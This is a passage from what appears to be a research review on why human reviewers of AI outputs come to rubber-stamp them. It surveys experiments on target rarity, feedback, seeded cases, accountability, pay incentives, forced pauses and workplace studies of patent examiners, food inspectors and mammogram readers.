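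Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, offers a closer comparison. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, in blocks where 80% or 20% of displays contained one. In the first experiment, 106 people learned after each trial whether they had been right. They missed more Ts when Ts were rare, and gave up sooner on displays without one. In the second, 98 people did the same task without feedback. Rarity had no reliable effect on their misses, but it led them to report more Ts that weren't there.

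The likely reason is that people learn from feedback how rare targets are. Someone who hears "correct" after nearly every "absent" answer learns to expect absence, while someone without feedback may wonder whether so many "absent" answers mean they are missing something. This fits the checking model, in which accurate feedback can reduce checking. The experiments suggest that misleading feedback can do the opposite. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too willing to report cancer.

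These results don't show that outcome feedback is bad for AI reviewers. Participants already knew what a T looked like, so they could learn little from feedback except how common Ts were. A loan reviewer might learn which applications the system tends to misjudge, and that could outweigh the effect of learning that misjudgments are rare. Loan reviewers would also get feedback later, since a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Summaries given after a whole block of trials are somewhat closer to that situation, and they had no reliable effect on the criterion, though all six estimates came from a single publication.

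The experiments give organisations whose AI system is usually right a reason not to constantly tell reviewers that they were right to approve. It seems better to tell reviewers which errors they missed and how they could have spotted them, although none of these experiments tested that on real files.

### Bursts of frequent errors

If people object less because errors seem rare, making errors seem more common should lead them to object more. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that improved detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback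 among long stretches with few targets and no feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, so part of the gain came from greater willingness to report a target.

The failure of slower responses suggests that pacing alone may not prevent rubber-stamping, since people given time to look may not use it. Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have also had disappointing results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Showing people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at made no difference. Filming participants improved their detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. Having two people search produced mixed results.

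Becker and colleagues repeated the burst experiment with 102 students and compared it with a more practical version. Students looked for a T among 12 letter-like shapes, and each did a control block in which 25 of 250 displays contained one. In another block, about half the students also saw a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, 25 of which contained a T. The other students saw 50 extra displays scattered throughout the block, all containing a T. Students got feedback only on the extra displays.

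Both versions improved detection on the ordinary displays by similar amounts. Students also took longer to decide that there was no T, 2.99 seconds on average instead of 2.76. Scattering the extra displays resembles the way airports plant images of weapons among real baggage scans, and the use of seeded cases in AI review.

However, this took many extra displays. The scattered version had one planted target for every five ordinary displays, which raised the overall share of targets from 10% to 25%. At the same rate, a bank with 1,000 real outputs would need 200 planted ones, and four in five of its reviewers' objections might then concern planted cases. If there were 20 real errors and reviewers caught both kinds equally well, the share would be nearer ten in eleven. This experiment cannot show whether far fewer planted cases would work.

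The benefit was also limited to the kinds of target that were planted. In a second experiment with 160 students, the target could be either a T or an O, and Becker and colleagues varied the proportion of each among the planted targets. When every planted target was a T, detection of Ts improved most and detection of Os didn't improve at all. Detection of Os improved even when only 20% of the planted targets were Os. Organisations that use seeded cases should therefore plant many kinds of error, including any they can think of but haven't yet seen in their own system.

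A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in the block with planted targets, but the students didn't inspect more shapes before giving up. They looked first at shapes resembling the target that appeared most often in the planted displays. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting guides people's search and doesn't lower the amount of evidence they want. A fourth experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback on the planted targets isn't essential.

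False alarms were too rare to show clearly whether planting leaves the criterion unchanged. From a starting rate of 0.5%, a criterion shift large enough to raise hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would raise false alarms only to about 0.9%. The eye movements are better evidence that the criterion stayed the same, since planting did not make students more likely to recognise a target once they had looked at it. The practical result is encouraging either way, because students caught more targets with no detectable rise in wrong rejections.

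### Accountability for the decision

Another way to make people check is to tell them that they will have to justify their decisions. This gives them more reason to catch errors without changing the cases they see. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people in a simulated cockpit who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed significantly less automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This also reduced automation bias, as participants missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to flag and followed fewer wrong instructions.

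In Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors than those with the better one, unless they were accountable. This suggests that accountable people corrected the additional bad advice. But if the students were spread evenly, each of the four combinations of aid and accountability had only about 13. Both aids were also wrong far more often than most organisations would accept. A check often finds an error when four in ten recommendations are wrong, but when only 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer has to keep checking through dozens of correct ones.

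Professionals reacted differently. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier and colleagues, 1998), airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of them that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

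Mosier and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that organisations should cultivate a sense of responsibility instead of imposing scrutiny. It compared pilots by how accountable they reported feeling afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The finding that the instruction itself had no effect deserves more attention. Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so another request to justify themselves may add little. Employed reviewers are probably more like pilots in this respect than like students, who would otherwise face no questions about their decisions.

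What people have to account for also matters. Under outcome accountability, others judge a decision by how it turned out, while under process accountability they judge how the person reached it, for instance whether they looked at the relevant evidence. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed research on people's judgments and concluded that careful, self-critical thinking is most likely when people know in advance that they must explain their process to an audience whose views they don't know. Being judged on outcomes can instead encourage people to defend what they have already decided.

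Outcome accountability is also weak when most outputs are correct, because a reviewer who approves everything unread will rarely have a bad outcome to explain. A supervisor who asked that reviewer to explain how they reached a randomly chosen approval would expose the problem at once. The advice to make people accountable to an audience whose views they don't know is also hard to follow in a workplace, because reviewers usually know whether their manager wants the queue cleared.

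Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that experimenters had usually been present as authority figures, and that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. Wilkins told 20 people that they would be interviewed after playing a simulation with an automated partner, and 20 others that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in their scores and in how many resources they shared, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their actions or how heavy they found the workload. Accountability may therefore work without a supervisor in the room, though participants were cooperating with the machine rather than trying to catch its errors.

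### Time on task

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, published the first major laboratory studies of long watches in 1948. People watched a clock-like dial and reported when the pointer made a double step. They detected fewer double steps after the first half hour, a pattern now known as the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also made the decline much smaller.

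Mackworth's result on feedback seems to conflict with the newer work on rare targets. The two may be compatible if feedback both keeps people alert and teaches them that targets are rare. The effect on alertness could matter more in a long, dull watch, and the effect on expectations could matter more in a short search.

The decline usually appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it within the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity fell between the first and last periods of a watch in the vast majority of these conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. By convention this is a fairly large effect, but effect size is measured relative to the variation in the data,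 so it needn't mean a large drop in performance. In an experiment by Klein and Feltmate, sensitivity fell from about 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity falls. A stricter criterion normally lowers both hits and false alarms. If people make almost no false alarms, these can barely fall, so part of the lost hits shows up as a loss of sensitivity in the calculations. Thomson and colleagues tested this by adding decoys. Participants looked for names of four-legged creatures in a stream of words, which for some participants included names of animals without four legs. When the researchers compared only the targets and the decoys, the apparent loss of sensitivity vanished and only the stricter criterion remained.

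Other researchers objected that this critique ignored much of the earlier literature. One experiment using a newer method, which models responses to weak and strong signals, did show a fall in sensitivity, along with a stricter criterion for responding and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. When researchers applied the method to a larger dataset, they found more lapses instead of a fall in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that measured losses of sensitivity can be artefacts but deny that they always are.

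Researchers disagree just as much about why detection declines. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* distinguishes overload theories, in which a demanding task uses up people's mental resources faster than they can recover, from underload theories, in which the task is so easy that people respond automatically and their minds wander. A third explanation is that people start out expecting too many targets and adjust during the session. If so, the vigilance decrement is partly the low-prevalence effect developing over time. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation, and Klein and Feltmate think that several causes usually operate at once. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause as a central open question after more than 75 years of work.

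The right pace for review depends on why reviewers' performance declines. If reviewers are overloaded, an organisation should slow the queue, but if they are underloaded, a slower queue could make matters worse and more varied work might help. If they have correctly learned that errors are rare, neither change would do much, and seeded cases look more promising. Short breaks are the safer choice because in experiments they have reduced the decline, and an organisation can use them without knowing its cause.

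It is much harder to infer how many cases a reviewer should get per hour. In the meta-analysis by See and colleagues, faster events went with a larger loss of sensitivity in some kinds of task and a slightly smaller loss in others. The events also came very fast by office standards. One typical experiment presented 15 or 30 sounds a minute, whereas a reviewer who spends five minutes on each loan application sees 12 cases an hour and has to read, compare and judge each one.

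## Experiments in which people review AI advice

More recent experiments come closer to the loan reviewer's job, because participants see a case with an AI's answer attached and decide whether to accept it. Most of those described here date from 2025 and 2026 and took place online. Some used a real AI system, while in others the researchers wrote the advice themselves to control when it was wrong.

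### Learning whether the advice was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people adjust to a good or bad AI adviser. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered each one again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

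The third experiment is the most useful for thinking about review. Its fifth question was the one that the participant had got right with the most confidence, so anyone who switched gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Jones and colleagues also decided at random who would learn the correct answer after each question. Of the 420 students, 203 had conversations, and the rest saw one-line hints without any argument. After a conversation, the following shares switched to the wrong answer:

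| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers came to distrust a bad adviser. Without that feedback, students were no more wary of an adviser that had been wrong four times than of one that had been right four times. (The ten-point difference in the second row is small enough to be chance.)

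However, feedback also seems to have made students more vulnerable to a good adviser's first mistake. After four correct answers, 67% of students with feedback accepted the adviser's first wrong answer, against 38% of those without (hit rates of 33% and 62%). The planned tests didn't examine this comparison separately, but each figure comes from roughly 50 students, and a gap of 29 points is more than chance would usually produce. The checking model also predicts this gap. The first column corresponds to the situation of an organisation whose AI is right 98% of the time.

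The downside of feedback may be smaller when people are already unsure of themselves. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had little confidence about. A good adviser persuaded 95% of participants with feedback and 90% without it. Even an adviser that participants knew had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61%.

Trust was also high from the start. In the fourth experiment, which compared a language model with human advisers, the model persuaded people in 83% of conversations and the humans in 65%. The model was already more persuasive in the first conversation, before anyone had seen its track record. New reviewers may therefore start out trusting the system and need evidence to become more careful.

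People without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, where participants felt fairly sure of their answers, the model persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But they didn't then treat the model as unreliable. They may have doubted their own objections because nobody confirmed them. If so, telling reviewers when they have caught a real error could be worthwhile even if the organisation gives no other feedback.

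Feedback on outcomes at work is rarely as clear as a correct answer on a screen. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested feedback closer to what a physician or lender would see. Physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

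In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the others, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

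Following the labels made it harder to see that they were wrong. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, because more of the first group got a drug that worked. A physician who compared the two groups would think the AI was right. The correct comparison is between treated patients with different labels, which is hard to keep track of over 60 cases. A bank that lends mainly to applicants its AI favours has a similar problem, and it also can't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

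Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying this result to real clinical decisions. The physicians had no medical history to examine, so only the label distinguished one patient from another, and nobody told them that the AI was experimental or might be wrong. Still, comparing the physicians with the students shows that feedback helped when it stated the correct answer and did little when people had to work out from a series of outcomes how reliable the AI was. A bank could do that work for its reviewers by reporting, for example, how often borrowers repaid their loans when a reviewer had approved them despite the AI rating them as risky.

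### Making it harder to object

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when rejecting an AI's answer takes more work than accepting it. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The workers said whether each figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and included errors such as swapped digits or the wrong year. Some workers could reject a figure with one click, while others also had to enter the correct one.

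Workers who had to enter the correct figure objected less often and caught fewer errors, as the checking model predicts when k goes up. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The researchers scored the last seven tables. Because four of these had wrong figures, the false objection rate must have fallen by at least a third more than the hit rate for accuracy to rise.

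One possible reason is that entering a correction leads reviewers to check their objection. A reviewer who suspects an error, looks up the right number in the table and finds the AI's number there will realise that the objection was mistaken. The experiment suggests that an organisation can ask for some work with each objection without making review worse overall, if the work helps the reviewer find out whether the objection is right. It doesn't show that penalties for overriding the AI are harmless, because a general form asking for reasons or a reprimand from a manager might not prompt the same check.

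Catching fewer errors in exchange for rejecting fewer correct outputs looks like a better trade when errors are rare. If 2% of outputs contain errors, the lower rate of wrong rejections would apply to 980 of every 1,000 outputs, and the lower rate of catching errors to 20.

Beck and colleagues also made the first three figures all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. This had no meaningful effect on how the workers handled the next seven. Like the students who didn't learn the correct answers, they had to judge for themselves whether the AI had been right, and they carried little over from one case to the next.

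The kind of error made much more difference. Workers caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules on what counted as a valid figure, although they had seen these rules in a tutorial, and the rules also appeared at the bottom of every screen. Making it easier to object would probably not have helped with these errors, because many workers didn't know the figures were wrong.

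### What a bonus pays for

Half the workers in the same experiment could also win a £0.75 bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure of performance. This result may not apply to rewards for quality in general, because the bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per eligible worker, on top of a fixed £1.95 for the task. Many workers probably assumed they wouldn't win it, and others may already have been doing their best.

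Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, had more success with a bonus for working without the AI. They start from a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and the person with probability P(H), accepting pays when

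P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose that a correct decision earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of solving a case alone is worth 1.2 pence. That effort is equivalent to 20 percentage points of accuracy, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone does better to accept advice that is right more than 60% of the time. The proposed remedy is a bonus for each case that the person solves correctly alone, equal to the value of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. In this example the bonus is 1.5 pence, which covers the effort on average and removes the reason to accept worse advice.

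To test this, Holstein and colleagues paid 180 people to identify what was in up to 30 distorted images within five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, and chose whether to follow it or solve the image themselves. There were three pay schemes, each with 60 people and the same maximum payout:

| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
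| Extra for solving it correctly oneself | None | 3p | 6p, only when the AI's confidence was low |
| Share of images where people followed the AI | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but neither changed accuracy much. The targeted bonus did best on images where people tend to outperform the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. Holstein and colleagues report all these differences as statistically significant. I am cautious about the accuracy gains, which are only 0.09 standard deviations overall and 0.25 on those images. With 60 people in each group, differences of around 0.18 are common by chance, and the weighting used in the analysis seems to make the results look more precise than they are. Reliance fell by more than 1.3 standard deviations under both bonuses, which is far too much to be due to chance.

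Some participants also got around the rules by choosing to solve an image and then entering the answer the AI had just given. The rate of these matching answers was 45% under the flat bonus, 32% under the targeted bonus and 17% under standard pay. Some of the matches probably reflect honest agreement, since people who solve more images will also match a correct AI more often. But several participants explained that they had clicked "solve" on images where they agreed with the AI because solving paid more.

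The experiments differed in both what they rewarded and how much they paid. Beck and colleagues paid workers for ranking among the most accurate, regardless of how they reached their answers. Holstein and colleagues paid people each time they chose to solve a case themselves. Everyone in the Holstein experiment also earned money for accuracy, but those on standard pay still followed the AI half the time. Paying for independent work changed that, but people clicked "solve", which the scheme measured, more reliably than they did the work it was meant to encourage, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict.

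The targeted bonus also has practical drawbacks. It requires an AI whose stated confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. People who received the bonus also reported a heavier mental load and got through fewer images (an average of 23.6, against 25.4 under standard pay).

### Time to think

In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants solved 30 problems with an AI. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, gave a final answer and learned which was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. People were more likely to accept wrong advice when they had just reported high trust. Medical doctors, for instance, accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

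The researchers then tried a forced pause. Whenever a participant's trust was above 8, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making a final decision. This reduced acceptance of wrong advice and improved accuracy at those moments. The test was small, with 30 people per group, and used school science questions. No group had a pause on every question, so we can't tell whether limiting the pause to moments of high trust matters.

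Srinivasan and Thomason also tested short explanations of why the AI might be wrong, and these helped less when people saw them every time. Reviewers who face the same pause a hundred times a day may likewise learn to wait it out without reconsidering the case. Timing pauses by trust would be difficult in a workplace, though, because reviewers would have to rate their trust in the AI after each case. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but couldn't do so accurately enough.

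A mandatory pause also differs from a lighter caseload, because people with fewer cases can still finish early by rushing, whereas people who must wait ten seconds gain nothing by deciding faster. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when time was short. In Beck and colleagues' own data, workers who took longer were no more accurate in a simple comparison, but were more accurate after adjustment for other characteristics. Neither result shows what would happen if an employer gave people more time, because the workers chose their own speed.

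### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers might defer less if they had to commit to a view before seeing the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became noticeably more likely to defer to it.

In a randomised trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable. Their performance fell along with the AI's, even among those who had to make their own classification first. The physicians' confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI.

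*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the trial, gives more of the figures. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%, while the physicians' fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. In the last stage, physicians who formed a view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, that gap could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that forming a view first helped.

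These physicians must have rejected at least 58% of the AI's answers in the last stage, because they were right 58% of the time and the AI was always wrong. They were therefore not rubber-stamping its advice, but they had difficulty knowing when to trust it. In the first stage they were less accurate than the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. The last stage was also unusually hard, because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display.

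Committing to an answer beforehand didn't protect students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues either. They had all recorded their own answers, and many still gave up correct ones that they had been very sure of. An initial view gives the reviewer something to compare with the AI's answer, but when the two differ, the reviewer still has to work out which is right.

### How often the AI is wrong, and in what way

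In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an influential early experiment on AI quality, professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from a better or a worse AI. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately. The result fits both the checking model and Aghion and Tirole's theory.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, held the error rate constant and varied which errors the AI made. In their experiment, 46 people used two AI systems to decide from symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each system was wrong in exactly half of its 60 cases. One had learned from balanced data. The other had learned mainly from dengue cases and diagnosed dengue far too often.

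With the dengue-heavy system, people who started with the right answer kept it 75% of the time when the system gave wrong advice, compared with 58% for the balanced system. But people who started with a wrong answer followed correct advice only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced system. They had apparently learned to dismiss the system instead of judging each diagnosis. This wasn't unreasonable, because the instructions said that dengue was very rare in Europe.

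People who used the dengue-heavy system caught more errors, but this doesn't show that they became better reviewers, because the system also seemed to influence their own judgment. Over the session they chose dengue more and more often, even before seeing the system's advice. Because von Felten and colleagues added this analysis after planning the study, the finding needs confirmation. If it holds up, a reviewer who sees many similar errors could come to both distrust the system and share its bias, which is a reason to vary the kinds of case each reviewer gets.

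Like most of the others, the experiment can't show what happens when errors are rare. More than half of the scored figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as were about three in ten answers from Srinivasan and Thomason's more accurate AI. The best evidence on rare errors still comes from studies in which people search for letters and weapons.

### When more overriding makes decisions worse

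People following an AI less is not always a success, though researchers often count it as one. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) show why in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether advertised prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants had to look at each advertisement for at least 20 seconds.

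Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. But the AI's advice was correct three times as often as it was wrong, which gave participants more chances to override correct advice. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (the hit rate) and 28% of the correct advice (the false objection rate). They could tell right from wrong advice slightly better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.3, compared with 2.49 for the careful Reviewer B in the earlier example.

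Their decisions were right about 64% of the time, so automatic approval would have been 11 percentage points more accurate. By the formula given earlier, their review was worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice was more than about 2.1 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. That seems unlikely for someone buying a car.

Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details. Mishra and colleagues expected this to help people spot wrong advice, particularly where the two assessments disagreed. Instead, people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. They rejected 25% of the correct advice instead of 30%, and 36% of the wrong advice instead of 42%. Since most advice was correct, this would tend to make decisions more accurate, but people had not become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

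An organisation could easily misread such a change. If it wants more overrides, it will see the falling override rate as a step towards rubber-stamping, but if it looks at overall accuracy, it may think its reviewers have become better at spotting errors.

### From short tasks to a job

Most of these tasks lasted minutes. Holstein and colleagues allowed five minutes for the images, and the median participant took 17 minutes to complete the used-car study. Some participants therefore finished before the vigilance decrement had much time to set in. Nobody reviewed for months, so approving had little time to become a habit, but participants also had little time to learn how the system tends to fail. An experienced loan officer may also know much more about loans than the participants knew about car prices or emissions rules.

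The experiments also leave out the consequences of objecting at work. Having to type a number is a mild deterrent compared with an angry manager or a lower performance rating. Participants had no colleagues waiting for the queue to clear and no reason to worry about their standing. The experiments therefore test real authority less than any other condition. They show that a little extra work can discourage objections, but not how many objections an employee would hold back to stay out of trouble.

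Pay could also work differently in a job. A few pence may matter little to an online worker, but a quality score that affects promotion could matter a lot to an employee, who would also have much longer to learn what earns a high score. In the experiment with image bonuses, people discovered in less than five minutes that they could click "solve" and copy the AI's answer.

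## Workplace experiments on time, feedback, variety and discretion

Studies of people at work fill some of these gaps. A few employers have let researchers vary working conditions at random. In other workplaces, a promotion rule or a computer that assigns tasks has changed conditions for reasons unrelated to how well people work, and researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment. The workers in these studies are experienced and handle real cases, and the data often cover years.

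The drawback is that researchers seldom know the right answer to each case, so they have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often patent examiners grant applications or how many violations food inspectors record. Most of these jobs are also only analogous to AI review. The closest are those of hiring managers and retail merchants who could overrule a computer's recommendation.

### Less time for each patent application

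A US patent examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art") and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so the examiner must grant it unless they can find a reason to refuse and explain it in writing. Granting a patent requires almost no justification. A loan reviewer is in a similar position if they can approve with one click but must justify an objection. Unlike the loan reviewer, the examiner isn't given a recommendation, and spends far longer on each case, 19 hours on average.

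Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used promotions at the US Patent Office to study the effect of review time. The Office allots examiners a set number of hours per application, and each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10–15%. For applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, examiners at pay grade GS-7 get 45.1 hours and those at GS-14 get 23.4. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of examiners, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive more deserving ones.

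Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner with themselves at other grades. This removes any lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners. The table shows the estimated changes from GS-7 to GS-14, in percentage points:

| Measure | Average | Change | Change with years of experience held constant |
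|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Obviousness as a share of the grounds for rejection | 45.4% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Share of the listed prior art that the examiner found | 54.6% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44.2% | – | −7.0 |

Examiners given less time searched less and granted more patents. They cut back most on rejections for obviousness, which take longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

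The comparison with Europe and Japan suggests that many of the extra grants were undeserved, since the patent offices there apply similar standards and spend more on each application, though some grants could have been justified. An 18.6-point rise would mean that about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 were extra. Those patents would have to be about 28 points less likely than the rest to succeed abroad to lower the average success rate by seven points. If they were a smaller share, the gap would have to be larger.

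Promotion also brings higher pay, but pay rises within a grade didn't increase grants. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down within the grade, which isn't what one would expect if examiners' growing experience made them lenient.

Supervision is harder to rule out. The last two promotions let examiners sign off more of their own decisions. Grants also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, but supervisors may have informally checked promoted examiners less. Frakes and Wasserman reply that examiners who were shirking would have no special reason to cut obviousness rejections, which is not very convincing because someone who wants to save effort would also drop the most laborious work first. Their better reply is that supervision could explain the pattern within grades only if supervisors relaxed suddenly at each promotion and then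 gradually became stricter again.

They estimate that giving every examiner as much time per case as a GS-7 gets would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000–45,000 patents a year. This is the best evidence here that time per case affects the quality of review, and it seems to conflict with the laboratory finding that slowing people's responses didn't help them find rare targets. But patent examiners work under a quota that the Office monitors every two weeks, and they can always use an extra hour to search more prior art. More time probably helps reviewers who want to check but lack the time. It would do little for a reviewer who approves a loan in ten seconds and already has time to spare.

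### Late inspections and long sessions

The time of day can also affect reviewers, even when the time they have per case stays the same. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied how scheduling affects how strict inspectors are. Food-safety inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, the fifth restaurant of the day would get about 12% fewer citations than if the inspector had visited it first. Inspections that might run past the end of the shift led to 5.1% fewer citations.

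Tiredness could explain the steady decline, but the end-of-shift effect looks more like a response to incentives, because an inspector who finds another violation at 5:30 has to stay and deal with it. In the checking model, an inspector has less incentive to check when checking takes up part of the evening, and the same would apply to a reviewer who can't leave until the queue is empty.

*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the research, also reports that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance. This resembles the laboratory result that a burst of frequent targets makes people report more of them. However, the previous case had little effect on the online workers who checked emissions figures. If it does affect people who review AI outputs, their strictness will depend partly on how the organisation orders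 the queue.

Fewer citations could mean inspectors missed more violations, or that they stopped citing trivial ones. It is hard to tell which without a second inspection of the same kitchen. Breast screening gives better evidence, because later medical tests show who had cancer.

In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms and say whether she should return for further tests. If they disagree, one or more colleagues decide. Readers work through batches of around 35 women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, reasoned that if attention flags during a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be least attentive to the same women. They therefore randomly assigned the second reader of each of 37,688 batches to see the cases in either the same order as the first reader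 or the opposite order. The trial involved 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women.

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points). This is probably because detection declined little during a batch, as a reader was about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first. The share of women whom a reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6% between those cases, so readers were mostly dropping recalls of healthy women.

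*Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, a later analysis by Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, examined longer sessions in the same data. It also included cancers discovered within three years of screening, which made it possible to estimate the hit rate as well as the number of cancers found. As readers went through 200 women's cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, their recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and their average reading time from 74 to 55 seconds. Their hit rate did not change significantly.

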